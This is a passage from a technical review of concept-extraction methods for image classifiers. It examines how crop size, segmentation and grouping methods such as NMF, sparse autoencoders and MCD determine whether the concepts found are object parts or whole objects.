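Sparse autoencoders use far more concepts than ACE or CRAFT. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) typically used five times as many concepts as the layer has dimensions. For the transformer DINOv2, that is 3,840 concepts, shared by all of ImageNet's classes.

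As a dictionary grows, a general concept may split into several narrower ones, just as "ear" split into brown and white ears. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a dictionary of 16,000 concepts for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one that responds to barbers but not to their clients. But a larger dictionary isn't always a finer version of a smaller one. According to *A Geometric Unification*, small changes in a dictionary's size or sparsity can produce very different concepts that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

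To make the concepts more consistent, Fel and colleagues developed the archetypal autoencoder, in which every concept vector must be, at least approximately, a weighted average of real activations. They compared it with an ordinary sparse autoencoder at sizes from 512 to 32,000 concepts. For each ImageNet class, they took the direction in which the class score increases, found the most similar concept vector, and averaged the similarities over all classes.

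If splitting destroyed the concepts for whole classes, this average should fall as the dictionary grows. For the ordinary autoencoder, it rose from 0.13 to 0.29 in a vision transformer and stayed at about 0.17 in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. A larger dictionary gives each class more chances of a match, so some increase is expected. A close match could also come from a part that occurs in only one class, such as a zebra's stripes, rather than from a whole object, since the two could point in nearly the same direction.

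In ResNet-50, the archetypal constraint affected the score more than dictionary size did. The ordinary autoencoder scored between 0.23 and 0.33 and the archetypal versions between 0.58 and 0.62, although the largest dictionary was about 60 times the size of the smallest. The constraint also affected how the autoencoders divided objects. For rabbits in DINOv2, the archetypal version separated ears, faces and paws more clearly than the ordinary one.

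Fel and colleagues also tested the methods on images whose correct concepts they knew. They made 12 sets of 2,000 collages, each showing four different objects, such as gems. They passed the collages uncut through several networks. The number of concepts always equalled the number of kinds of object, between 9 and 20. For each kind, they looked for a single concept whose weight could show whether that object was present.

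With ResNet-50, this worked 76% of the time for K-means, 83% for PCA and for a relative of NMF, 82% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and 96% for the archetypal one. Scores around 80% are weaker than they look because, with 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

This test is the best evidence that the grouping method matters, because the network, the images and the number of concepts were fixed. From the same activations, some methods found a separate concept for nearly every object, while others often failed. The test doesn't show whether they failed by splitting an object or by blending it with others. It also used collages, where a gem is easier to separate from its neighbours than an ear is from the rest of a dog.

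### Stability across different images

If the grouping method divided objects arbitrarily, one might expect the concepts to change whenever the images did. Fel and colleagues tested this in 2023 by applying each method repeatedly to different 1,000-image subsets of the data.

The methods return concepts in no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total similarity. Suppose one subset gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another gives (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.2). The algorithm pairs ear with ear and nose with nose, and the average cosine similarity is 0.99. Pairing them in the order listed would give an average of only 0.15.

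Lower scores in the published results mean more stable concepts:

| | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

If the score is one minus the cosine similarity, matched NMF vectors in ResNet-50 had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for K-means and 0.62 for PCA. K-means and NMF have an advantage because their vectors contain no negative numbers when the activations contain none, so even unrelated concepts can't have a similarity below zero. PCA can return the same direction with its sign reversed, which would count as a complete mismatch unless the matching ignores the sign.

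Sparse autoencoders are much less stable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues changed only the random starting point and reported the similarity between runs, so higher scores are better. With 2,000 concepts for DINOv2, an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the archetypal version. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of just 0.58 to its closest match in another. Someone who ran the ordinary method only once could easily mistake such a concept for a lasting feature of the network.

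NMF's concepts are stable enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain CRAFT's eyes, noses and ears. But the 2023 test changed only which images went into each subset, not how the researchers cut them or how many concepts they requested. The paper mentions 16,000 images per class, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so most of these were probably crops. If the crops in every subset are too small to show a dog's whole head, NMF can return the same ears and noses each time, even if larger crops would have produced a head.

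## What happens when the size or shape of the pieces changes

Extracting concepts again from larger crops would help explain why the springer's ears and nose appear as separate concepts. The comparison has to be between concept vectors rather than example pictures, because a crop twice as wide shows more of the dog even if the vector still represents ears.

Crop size can also change the concept vectors by changing how much of each crop a part fills. An ear 40 pixels wide and high fills 39% of a 64-pixel crop, 10% of a 128-pixel crop and 3% of a 224-pixel photograph. Global average pooling shrinks the ear's contribution to the activation in roughly the same proportion. With large crops, leaving ears out of the dictionary therefore adds little to NMF's reconstruction error, so an ear concept can disappear even though the network still has a distinct direction for ears.

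Increasing the crop size from 64 to 128 pixels also halves the enlargement, from 3.5 to 1.75 times, and usually means fewer crops per photograph. A fair test would have to separate these effects from the change in what each crop shows.

### Crop size and faithfulness

*FACE*, the 2025 method that reuses CRAFT's cropping, directly tests the effect of crop size. It varies the width of the crops for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and measures how faithful the resulting concepts are. The test uses classes from ImageNet and from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

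Their deletion score sets the weights of the most important concepts to zero, one concept after another, and averages the loss of accuracy:

deletion score = (1 / (*r* + 1)) Σ (accuracy₀ − accuracyₖ)

Here *r* is the number of concepts and accuracyₖ is the accuracy after *k* removals. With 25 concepts, a network whose accuracy stayed at 100% for five removals and then fell to zero would score 0.77. The insertion score is the average accuracy as concepts are added back in order of importance, starting from none.

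Crops wider than about 60 pixels did better on both scores and concentrated importance on fewer concepts. The researchers still settled on 64 pixels, partly because CRAFT uses that width and partly because larger crops are coarser and might hide details that a reader needs.

The measurements gave them a reason not to use pieces narrower than about 60 pixels, but they avoided much wider pieces for the reader's sake. They ran no study with people, so this was a guess about what readers need. The width they chose, which keeps a whole dog out of the dictionary, is therefore partly based on that guess.

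The deletion score will tend to rise as concepts get broader, whether the network represents a dog as a whole or in parts. Removing a concept for an entire dog takes away most of the evidence for "springer", while removing the ears leaves the eyes and nose. The better scores for larger crops therefore don't show that ResNet-34 has concepts for whole objects. The concentration of importance is more suggestive, because it would result if separate parts had merged into one concept. That merging is still a guess, since the test gives only scores and doesn't identify which concepts survived.

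### How much changes when the crops stay the same

Other results in *FACE* give an idea of how far a concept list can move without any change in the cutting. The method adds a penalty to NMF, so that it minimises

½ ‖**A** − **UW**ᵀ‖² + λ · KL(*h*(**A**) ‖ *h*(**UW**ᵀ))

where *h* is the last part of the network, which turns activations into predictions. KL divergence measures how far the predictions from the reconstructed activations depart from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

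CRAFT and FACE both use small crops and NMF, but they fit the dictionary differently, which was enough to change which concept ranked as most important. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's top concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, while FACE's was the face.

How the dictionary was fitted also affected how well it preserved the network's predictions. Of the COCO train pictures that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, only 40% were still classified correctly after CRAFT's reconstruction, compared with all of them after FACE's. CRAFT's drop in accuracy therefore can't be due to small crops alone.

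The penalty's contribution is less clear. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet images, the average KL divergence was 0.302 at every penalty strength λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, the value the researchers used for ImageNet in their later tests. The divergence was the same when the penalty was practically zero, so the penalty can't be having much effect. However, the starting values of the fit mattered a great deal. For the golf class, replacing the standard values with random ones lowered the deletion score from 0.92 to 0.39.

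The researchers also compared their method with ACE, and here the shape of the pieces changes too.

| | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| ICE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| CRAFT | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| *FACE* | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

ACE's low scores have been attributed to superpixels, which can create artificial edges and break things into fragments. Superpixels may be part of the explanation, but ACE also groups segments with K-means, scores concepts with TCAV and discards most of its segments, and these choices could lower its scores too. ICE, which applies NMF to the feature maps of uncut images, uses no superpixels and still did slightly worse than ACE on deletion for ImageNet.

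### One network at four crop sizes

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) extracted concepts from the same network at each of four piece sizes. Fragmentation was incidental to their aim, which was to train a small "student" network so that its concepts, and the relations between them, resembled those of a larger "teacher".

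Pont and Garth used images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures only 32 pixels wide. They used either the whole picture or a grid of overlapping crops, each enlarged to 32 pixels. Following CRAFT, they moved the crop window by about 80% of its width at a time, which matches the step implied by the crop counts in other studies. Their smallest crops cover about the same share of the picture as CRAFT's 64-pixel crops.

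| Pieces | Crop width | Share of the picture | Enlargement | Average gain, all tests | Average gain, dictionaries of different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 32 pixels | 100% | None | −0.35 | Negative |
| 2 × 2 | 18 pixels | 32% | 1.8 times | +1.05 | +0.48 |
| 3 × 3 | 12 pixels | 14% | 2.7 times | +1.78 | +1.16 |
| 4 × 4 | 9 pixels | 8% | 3.6 times | +1.88 | +1.39 |

At each crop size, Pont and Garth extracted four separate dictionaries from the teacher, with 2, 5, 10 and 20 concepts. They trained a student to match one dictionary, then tested it on all four by measuring how well a linear formula could recover the teacher's concept weights from the student's activations on new images. The gains in the last two columns are improvements, in percentage points of explained variation, over a student trained with an established method that preserves similarities between images.

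With whole pictures, a student improved on the dictionary it had trained with but not, on average, on the others. With crops, it improved on the others too. For example, at the finest scale, a student trained on the 20-concept dictionary did 4.94 points better on the 10-concept dictionary, although the two had been extracted independently.

Pont and Garth suggest that local concepts may capture reusable structure that different dictionaries share, while global concepts depend more on the particular dictionary. This would fit the view that the network itself represents parts, because a part it represents separately should appear whether one extracts 10 concepts or 20. A less interesting explanation, which they also mention, is that the comparison method recovers local concepts less well and so leaves more room for improvement.

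The poor carry-over for whole pictures could also come from the small size of the dictionaries rather than a weakness in the network's response to whole objects. The dictionaries cover all 100 classes with at most 20 concepts, so each whole-picture concept has to represent something many classes share instead of one kind of object. The best way to sort 100 classes into two groups may have little in common with the best way to sort them into 20. Local features such as fur or a straight edge may be less affected.

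The researchers also tuned the strength of the training signal separately for each crop size and dictionary, with values from 0.2 to 30. This makes sense for getting the best student, but it means the gains don't come from the crops alone.

None of these tests compares one crop size with another. They measure how well a student trained on 20 concepts from small crops recovers 10 concepts from small crops, but not whether any of those concepts reappears when the crops are larger. The dictionaries would suit that comparison because the teacher, layer, extraction method and numbers of concepts were the same at all four sizes.

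### Coarser and finer segments in ACE

An older paper, *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023), varied the number of superpixels in ACE and examined the resulting concepts. The study concerns industrial inspection, where ACE's practice of enlarging segments is a problem because size can determine whether a hole is a normal feature or a defect.

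The researchers trained three kinds of network, ten times each, to recognise cracks in concrete, coloured marks on metal nuts and coloured marks on leather. They ran ACE with 15, 50, 80 or 200 segments per image, and with the standard combination of 15, 50 and 80. They always set k-means to 25 clusters and counted a cluster as a concept if it had more than three members. They judged by eye whether each concept showed the defect. The table shows their results averaged over the three kinds of network.

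| Segments per image | Cracks: concepts | Showing the defect | Nuts: concepts | Showing the defect | Leather: concepts | Showing the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.6 | 54% | 4.3 | 9% | 3.4 | 7% |
| 50 | 14.6 | 54% | 10.8 | 14% | 11.7 | 3% |
| 80 | 14.5 | 44% | 13.7 | 14% | 15.5 | 2% |
| 200 | 18.7 | 17% | 15.9 | 15% | 21.5 | Under 1% |
| 15, 50 and 80 | 14.1 | 64% | 10.4 | 32% | 9.4 | 10% |

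Finer segments gave more concepts for the nuts and the leather, even though the number of clusters stayed at 25. Much of the increase probably comes from having more pieces to cluster. The dataset has only 22 pictures of marked nuts, so 15 segments per picture give at most 330 pieces, and many of the 25 clusters end up with three members or fewer. Using 200 segments per picture gives enough pieces to fill more of the clusters.

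The share of concepts that showed a crack fell from 54% to 17% as the segments got smaller. A crack is thin, so when ACE cuts an image into 200 segments, most of them contain only plain concrete, and so do most clusters. The networks classified about 99.9% of the images correctly and were the same at every setting, so the drop reflects the mix of segments rather than a change in how much the networks rely on cracks.

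Whether ACE found a concept for the red marks on the nuts varied between runs. It found one with 15 segments per image, none with 50, and one again with 200. The number of segments wasn't the only difference, because the first run used 10 clusters and the other two used 25, and the last also used more regular superpixels. The network classified the test images perfectly, so it must have had some way of telling marked nuts from unmarked ones. Someone who had tried only 50 segments could have concluded that the network ignored the marks.

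### Pieces at their original scale

Posada-Moreno and colleagues proposed their own method, SPACE, to avoid the enlargement. It works as follows.

1. Divide each image into a grid of square patches, for example 4 by 4.
2. Use Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap of the areas that matter to the network's answer, to rank the patches, and keep the top 10%.
3. Repeat each patch like a bathroom tile until it fills the network's input, so that a hole 10 pixels wide stays 10 pixels wide.
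4. Group the activations with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need to know their number in advance.
5. Score the groups with TCAV.

Tiling has its own drawbacks, because it produces seams and shows the network the same crack many times. The researchers argue that seams rarely matter in inspection, where the defects are small and local, but they advise against tiling when the images already contain similar lines.

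With a 4-by-4 grid, SPACE found an average of 4.1 concepts for cracked concrete, and 3.9 of them showed cracks. With an 8-by-8 grid, it found 14.1, of which 12.8 showed cracks. The finer grid seems to fragment one kind of defect into more concepts. Enlargement can't be the cause, since SPACE doesn't enlarge anything. However, the finer grid also produces four times as many patches, and OPTICS may find more groups simply because it has more data.

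By contrast, patch size made little difference when the researchers analysed metal castings from a factory. SPACE found seven concepts with patches 100 pixels wide and eight with patches 50 pixels wide. Both lists included pinholes, which were the actual defect, as well as a yellow line along one edge and letters on the back. An expert explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters, so the line and the letters were real clues for the network to learn. ACE found the yellow lines but never produced a concept specifically for pinholes.

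These were single runs, and not all of them were so stable. For the metal nuts, halving the patch width raised the number of concepts SPACE found from 3 to 18. For concrete, one run with a 6-by-6 grid found only one concept, while the average over ten networks of the same type was 11.

The way a method presents its pieces also affected how important they appeared. In the closely examined runs on images of concrete, SPACE's crack concepts had a TCAV score of 1, the maximum. Most of ACE's crack concepts scored close to 0, and none of its concepts, crack or otherwise, scored above 0.61. A low score can therefore mean that the network responds poorly to a stretched segment on a grey background, even when the same feature in its normal surroundings determines the network's answer.

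### Pieces shaped like objects

Squares and superpixels cut through objects where a person would see no boundary. HU-MCD instead gets its pieces from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines the things in a picture. Grobrügge and colleagues applied HU-MCD to 400 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes.

HU-MCD sends each outline through the classifier as a mask. This is difficult at the mask's edge, where a filter covers both visible and hidden pixels. An existing version of this technique fills the hidden pixels near the edge with the average of their visible neighbours. Grobrügge and colleagues found this unsuitable for outlines as tight as SAM's, because it could turn a neatly cut-out tyre into a uniform, shapeless patch.

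HU-MCD lets the first layer process the uncut image and applies the mask only afterwards. In ResNet-50, the filters of the first layer are 7 pixels wide, so the network receives a narrow band of context around each piece. This is a problem for backgrounds. If someone cuts a dog out of a photograph of a lawn, the band around the dog-shaped hole could reveal the dog. To reduce this risk, HU-MCD shrinks any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image by the width of the filter.

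SAM also determines the number of concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues set the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image, rather than fixing it at 10 or 25. According to their supplement, this is why the police van had more clusters than the airliner. The rule is less arbitrary than a fixed number, but it ties the number of concepts to the size of the pieces, and it would be useful to vary the two separately. If SAM divided vans more finely, HU-MCD would use smaller pieces and more clusters, even with the same classifier.

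The researchers recruited 41 people online to compare HU-MCD with ACE and with MCD, the method HU-MCD extends. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted and examples of five concepts from the same class. Participants chose the concept they thought the region belonged to, and could pick up to three or none if they were unsure. They also marked the concepts they could recognise and described them in one or two words. Each person answered five questions per method.

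| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that people could recognise | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable concepts with a description of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

A random guess at a single concept would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that. MCD's concepts were often recognisable but hard to tell apart, because several concepts for the same class looked much the same.

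ACE did far worse here than in the intruder task, where people were right 99% of the time. The two results can both be true, since finding an odd image among tyres is easier than choosing between five concepts from the same class. But the worse result here suggests that ACE's concepts are less distinct than they seemed in the intruder task.

HU-MCD's concepts included whole objects as well as parts and surroundings, such as human hands for the tailed frog. Whole objects appeared even though the researchers used SAM's finest division of each image. This fits the critics' prediction that concepts will include whole objects once the pieces are large enough to hold them, but it doesn't show what the network does with the object. A segment showing an entire frog will produce some activation, and frogs will probably resemble each other more than they resemble leaves, so a cluster of frogs is likely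 to form in almost any good classifier.

Object-shaped masks also introduce a human bias. According to Grobrügge and colleagues, SAM produces segments that people can interpret because it learned from human-annotated masks. If the annotators tended to outline tyres and windows but not the left half of a bonnet, SAM will do the same, and HU-MCD can't return a concept for that half even if the classifier relies on it. Testing whether people recognise the pieces can't detect this problem, because it favours pieces with familiar outlines whether or not the classifier relies on them.

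In their other test, which didn't involve human judgement, the researchers masked concepts in 500 new images in order of importance and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. HU-MCD ranked the concepts better than ACE, and about as well as MCD or better. When the researchers started from a fully masked image and revealed concepts one by one, ACE's order was barely better than a random one.

These curves plot accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, which may give tight outlines an advantage. A square or coarse grid that covers a whole dog also covers some lawn, while an exact mask covers only the dog. HU-MCD could therefore remove more evidence per pixel even if its importance scores were no better than those of other methods.

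### Pieces guided by the network

The network under study can also influence where the cuts go. Activation-Based Concepts, a method by Bianchi and colleagues, uses the network's activations to decide which regions of a photograph become pieces. Neuro-Activated Superpixels, a method from 2024, similarly derives segments from a classifier's activations instead of from colour. Its developers intended it for heatmaps of important regions, but the segments could also serve as pieces for concept extraction.

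This answers the complaint that the pieces have nothing to do with the network, but it doesn't guarantee that an object stays in one piece. Suppose a van's wheels and bodywork both activate the network strongly but in different ways. A method that looks for strong activity would keep the van together, while one that looks for similar activity would separate the wheels from the bodywork. Someone still has to choose between the two methods and decide how similar the activity must be for parts to stay together.

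Bianchi and colleagues tested whether people could understand the concepts by having 216 participants play a matching game. Participants answered correctly 94.91% of the time with Activation-Based Concepts and 69.33% of the time with CRAFT, so they made about six times as many mistakes with CRAFT.

The clearest benefit so far is to the reader, and the effect on the network was much less clear. When the researchers removed concepts in order of importance, the two methods produced similar curves. If CRAFT had split concepts that the network treats as one, removing an intact concept should do more damage than removing a fragment, so the curve for Activation-Based Concepts should fall faster. The similar curves give little sign of this, although the two methods may divide the evidence between different numbers of concepts.

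Even that benefit may not come from the cutting, because Activation-Based Concepts also filters and merges its concepts and chooses their number automatically. Merging alone could make a matching game much easier, because participants would no longer have to choose between two nearly identical groups of ears. One could test this by applying the same filtering and merging to CRAFT's concepts and repeating the game.

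### Whether any test isolates the cutting

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What else changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FACE* | Width of the crops | Network, grouping method, number of concepts | Enlargement | Better scores above about 60 pixels |
| Pont and Garth | Whole pictures and three grids of crops | Teacher network, layer, extraction method, numbers of concepts | Enlargement, crops per image, strength of the training signal | More carry-over between dictionaries from smaller crops |
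| Posada-Moreno and colleagues, ACE | 15 to 200 superpixels per image | Networks, layer, 25 clusters | Enlargement, number of pieces | More concepts for nuts and leather; fewer crack concepts among those for concrete |
| Posada-Moreno and colleagues, SPACE | Fineness of the grid | Networks, layer, clustering algorithm, scale of the pieces | Number of pieces, number of concepts | More crack concepts from finer grids; stable concepts in one pair of runs on castings |
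| Grobrügge and colleagues | HU-MCD, ACE or MCD | Image classes, questions for participants | Masking, grouping, number of concepts, scoring | People matched HU-MCD's concepts best |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Activation-Based Concepts or CRAFT | The matching game | Filtering, merging, number of concepts | Far fewer mistakes, similar removal curves |

None of these studies isolates the effect of how images are cut. Among those that examined the concepts themselves, the ACE runs by Posada-Moreno and colleagues come closest. They show that the size of the pieces can determine whether a feature appears in the list of concepts. But a crack or a coloured mark doesn't have parts the way a dog does, so these runs can't show whether ears and noses would merge into one concept.

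The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. For a single class, one could extract the same number of concepts from small and large pieces, with equally many pieces of each size, and pair up the concept vectors by similarity. Masks like HU-MCD's would keep every piece at its original scale. Some disagreement is normal even when the size stays the same. In ResNet-50, NMF's vectors from different sets of images seem to have had an average similarity of about 0.86. If the vectors from small and large pieces were about that similar, the size of the pieces would hardly matter. If they were much less similar, and no combination of the small-piece vectors could reproduce one of the large-piece vectors, the small pieces would have hidden a response to something larger than a part.

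## What appears when the image is left whole

Some methods pass the whole image through the network and group the activations from different positions. If these methods also find parts such as ears and wheels, then part-level concepts don't require cutting up the input, even if cutting makes them more likely.

### How ICE works

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing ACE's clustering of segments with ICE. ICE usually works on a network's last convolutional layer.

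1. ICE passes *n* photographs of one class through the network and records the layer's output, a block of *n* × *h* × *w* × *c* numbers. Here *h* and *w* are the height and width of the grid of positions, and *c* is how many numbers each position has.
2. It flattens the block into a matrix **V** with *n*·*h*·*w* rows and *c* columns, so every position in every photograph becomes a row.
3. NMF approximates **V** by **SP**. The rows of **P** are the concept vectors, and **S** holds the score of each position on each concept.
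4. ICE folds each column of **S** back into the grid, which gives one heatmap per concept and photograph.

For 100 photographs and ResNet-50, **V** has 4,900 rows of 2,048 numbers. CRAFT also uses NMF, but Fel and colleagues first average over the positions in each crop, so a crop gives one row instead of 49.

In the last layer, the concepts' contributions to the class score have a simple form. If **w** is the list of weights for the class and *b* a constant, then for one photograph

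score = mean(**S**)**Pw** + mean(**V** − **SP**)**w** + *b*

where the means run over the photograph's positions. A concept contributes its average score multiplied by its entry in **Pw**. The middle term is the evidence that the concepts miss.

ACE segments images with SLIC, but ICE has no segmentation step. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) gives this as a reason for preferring ICE. ICE also does not use position to tell concepts apart. All positions share the dictionary **P**, and Kůr and colleagues describe each concept as a whole map of coefficients, one for each location. Grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom get the same scores if their activations are the same. ICE could separate them only if the network responded to them differently, perhaps because one borders the sky and the other a dog.

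### Whether ICE finds parts

Zhang and colleagues write that most positions in photographs of one class describe a part, "e.g. eye, mouth or ear of a dog", and that NMF can separate the directions that occur most often. This explains why the method should find parts, but doesn't show how many it found.

Later comparisons suggest that ICE's concepts are about as local as those from crops. *FACE* reports that ICE's top concept for people with grey hair is the forehead. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compares pictures side by side and concludes that ICE, CRAFT and FACE all tend to highlight coarse regions of the object or isolated textures. That judgement comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but it gives no sign that uncut photographs produce concepts of whole objects while crops produce concepts of parts.

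The importance scores in *FACE* also suggest that leaving the image whole doesn't merge an object's parts into one concept. If it did, importance should concentrate on that concept. *FACE* measures how unevenly importance is spread over 25 concepts with the Gini index, which is 0 if all concepts matter equally and close to 1 if one dominates. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the index was 0.54 for ICE, which leaves the image whole, and 0.84 for CRAFT, which crops it. ICE's index was also lower on the other two datasets, and on all three with a second network. However, importance could be spread just as evenly if several part vectors each carried some of the network's response to the whole object.

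This could happen in the earlier van example. Suppose the whole-van unit, the third number in each vector, responds at every position on the van in a full photograph. The wheels then give (1, 0, 1) and the bodywork (0, 1, 1). ICE can recover both vectors exactly, but a reader would see one heatmap over the wheels and another over the bodywork. If the user asked for a third concept, NMF could return (0, 0, 1), whose heatmap would cover the van. The reconstruction error would not favour that solution, however, because two concepts already fit perfectly.

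The way ICE displays its heatmaps can also make a concept look smaller than it is. Zhang and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and highlight only the areas above 0.5. If a concept scores 10 on a dog's ear, 4 on the rest of the dog and 0 on the grass, the map highlights only the ear, while a threshold of 0.3 would highlight the whole dog.

### ICE's fidelity and its study with people

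Because ICE can turn concepts back into activations, Zhang and colleagues could check how often the network made the same prediction from the reconstructed activations as from the originals. They built dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 species in a dataset of bird photographs, using PCA, NMF and K-means in turn. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and K-means did worst.

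With 30 or more concepts, replacing the original activations with those from PCA or NMF lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%. This loss is small, but the test considered only the top five classes as candidates. The result suggests that a dictionary of local concepts from uncut photographs can capture most of the information the classifier uses. It doesn't rule out a response to the whole object, because the part vectors may contain that response.

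Leaving the image whole doesn't guarantee a better dictionary either. In *FACE*'s tests of ResNet-34 on ImageNet, ICE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than CRAFT's did (a KL divergence of 0.36 against 0.24). On COCO, the two were nearly equal.

In the human study, 157 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues later adapted this task for HU-MCD.

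| Network and photographs | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA clearly in every row, but it beat K-means by a statistically significant margin only for Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues describe K-means as the ACE baseline, assuming that clustering positions gives results similar to clustering segments. Nobody in the study saw concepts from actual segments, so the table compares ways of grouping the same uncut photographs and doesn't show whether cutting makes concepts easier or harder to understand.

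### Concepts with more than one dimension

ICE and MCD both take activations from positions in uncut photographs. ICE gives every concept a single direction. In MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues instead use spaces of several dimensions, partly to avoid "fragmentation into a large number" of narrow concepts.

To find these spaces, MCD uses a technique from *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012). The technique first writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. These combinations link activations that lie in the same space, and a second step groups the activations that are strongly linked. MCD then applies PCA to each group to find the directions that span it.

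Suppose wheels photographed from different angles give the vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1), while bodywork gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The third wheel vector is the sum of the first two, with no contribution from the bodywork vectors. The technique can therefore put all the wheels in one plane and the bodywork on a line. NMF would need two vectors to describe the wheels, which a reader might mistake for two concepts.

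Vielhaben and colleagues compared the methods on ten ImageNet classes by counting the concepts each needed to cover half of the squared class weights. For a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts, while single directions needed 146.7. But MCD's concepts averaged 44.2 dimensions each, or roughly 210 in total, so its description was no simpler even though it used far fewer concepts.

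They label the single directions "ICE", but these come from PCA. Fel and colleagues also equate ICE with PCA in *Archetypal SAE*, but in 2023 Fel and colleagues listed it as an NMF method. Zhang and colleagues recommend the NMF version. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 146.7 how many concepts ICE would need with NMF.

MCD finds parts in uncut photographs. For the beach wagon, an estate car, the five concepts from a standard ResNet-50 corresponded roughly to the car's body, windows, roof and wheels, and to the street. With the improved training, some concepts covered broader views of the car. Vielhaben and colleagues later say the opposite, that the improved network has the narrower concepts, so their comparison of the two networks is hard to use. The concepts are still good evidence that a method can separate the parts of a car without anyone cutting up the image.

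### One dog from the same activations

Grouping still matters a lot when the photographs are left uncut. For the golden retriever, MCD separated the dog's head from its fur, but two variants that required concepts to be at right angles to each other found only one concept for the whole dog, using the same network and photographs. A shortage of concepts can't explain why they didn't separate the head from the fur, because one of the variants was PCA with 142 directions for this class.

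The other variant started from MCD's own groups and rotated each one to be at right angles to those before it. This can merge the parts of a dog into one concept. Suppose the head gives (1, 0, 3) and the fur gives (0, 1, 3), where the third number is a response that both share. If the head's direction comes first, the fur has a component of length 2.8 along it, which leaves a component of only 1.4 for a separate fur concept. A program that assigns each position to its strongest concept will therefore assign the fur to the "head", and the heatmap for "head" will cover the dog. If the directions don't have to be at right angles, the same program can describe the fur entirely with the fur's own vector.

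This merger would not happen if the head and the fur had nothing in common. It suggests that different parts of the retriever share a substantial response in ResNet-50, along with differences that MCD can detect. Vielhaben and colleagues similarly suspect that the right angles prevent concepts from reflecting their natural similarity. MCD's concepts for the same class were 1.19 apart on average, on a scale from 0 for identical spaces to 1.57 for spaces at right angles.

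The researchers counted the single dog concept as a failure. Removing it would make the network's accuracy fall as steeply as possible, but a reader would learn no more from the concept than from an ordinary heatmap of the important area. That is a sensible objection to an explanation, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer methods that divide objects, whether or not the network represents the object as one thing.

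### Whether one space is one concept

If an object's parts all fall in one space, MCD lists a single concept, but the network may still distinguish the parts. For example, the vectors for the head and the fur, (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), lie in a common plane. A method that used this plane as its concept would give them equal scores, since both have a length of about 3.2, and the heatmap would show an undivided dog. But the vectors occupy different places in the plane, so a later layer could easily tell them apart.

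Counting spaces can't settle how many concepts the network has because, as Vielhaben and colleagues point out, a single concept with enough dimensions could cover most of the activations. It is more useful to look at how activations vary within the space. If the head and the fur form two separate groups there, the network distinguishes them, and calling the plane "dog" is a choice about how much detail to report. If the activations spread evenly from one to the other, there is no obvious place to divide them.

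Someone with the plane can recover both parts from it, along with anything they share, whereas a response missing from a dictionary of small crops is lost.

### Sparse autoencoders on patch tokens

Vision transformers allow a similar analysis at a finer scale, using the activation of each patch, called a patch token. Many also have a whole-image token, which collects information from all the patches.

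In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP ViT-L's tokens for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They took 256 patch tokens and one whole-image token per image, all from the network's second-to-last layer. They kept 3,103 of the autoencoder's 32,768 concepts, discarding those that never responded strongly or that responded to too many images. They then asked GPT-4o to name each concept in two or three words from the five images that activated it most.

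The concepts found for cars included bumpers, grilles, seat belts and rear-view mirrors, but also car accidents. Those for dogs included leads, puppies and groups of dogs. Patch tokens from a single layer can therefore yield concepts for parts, whole objects and scenes.

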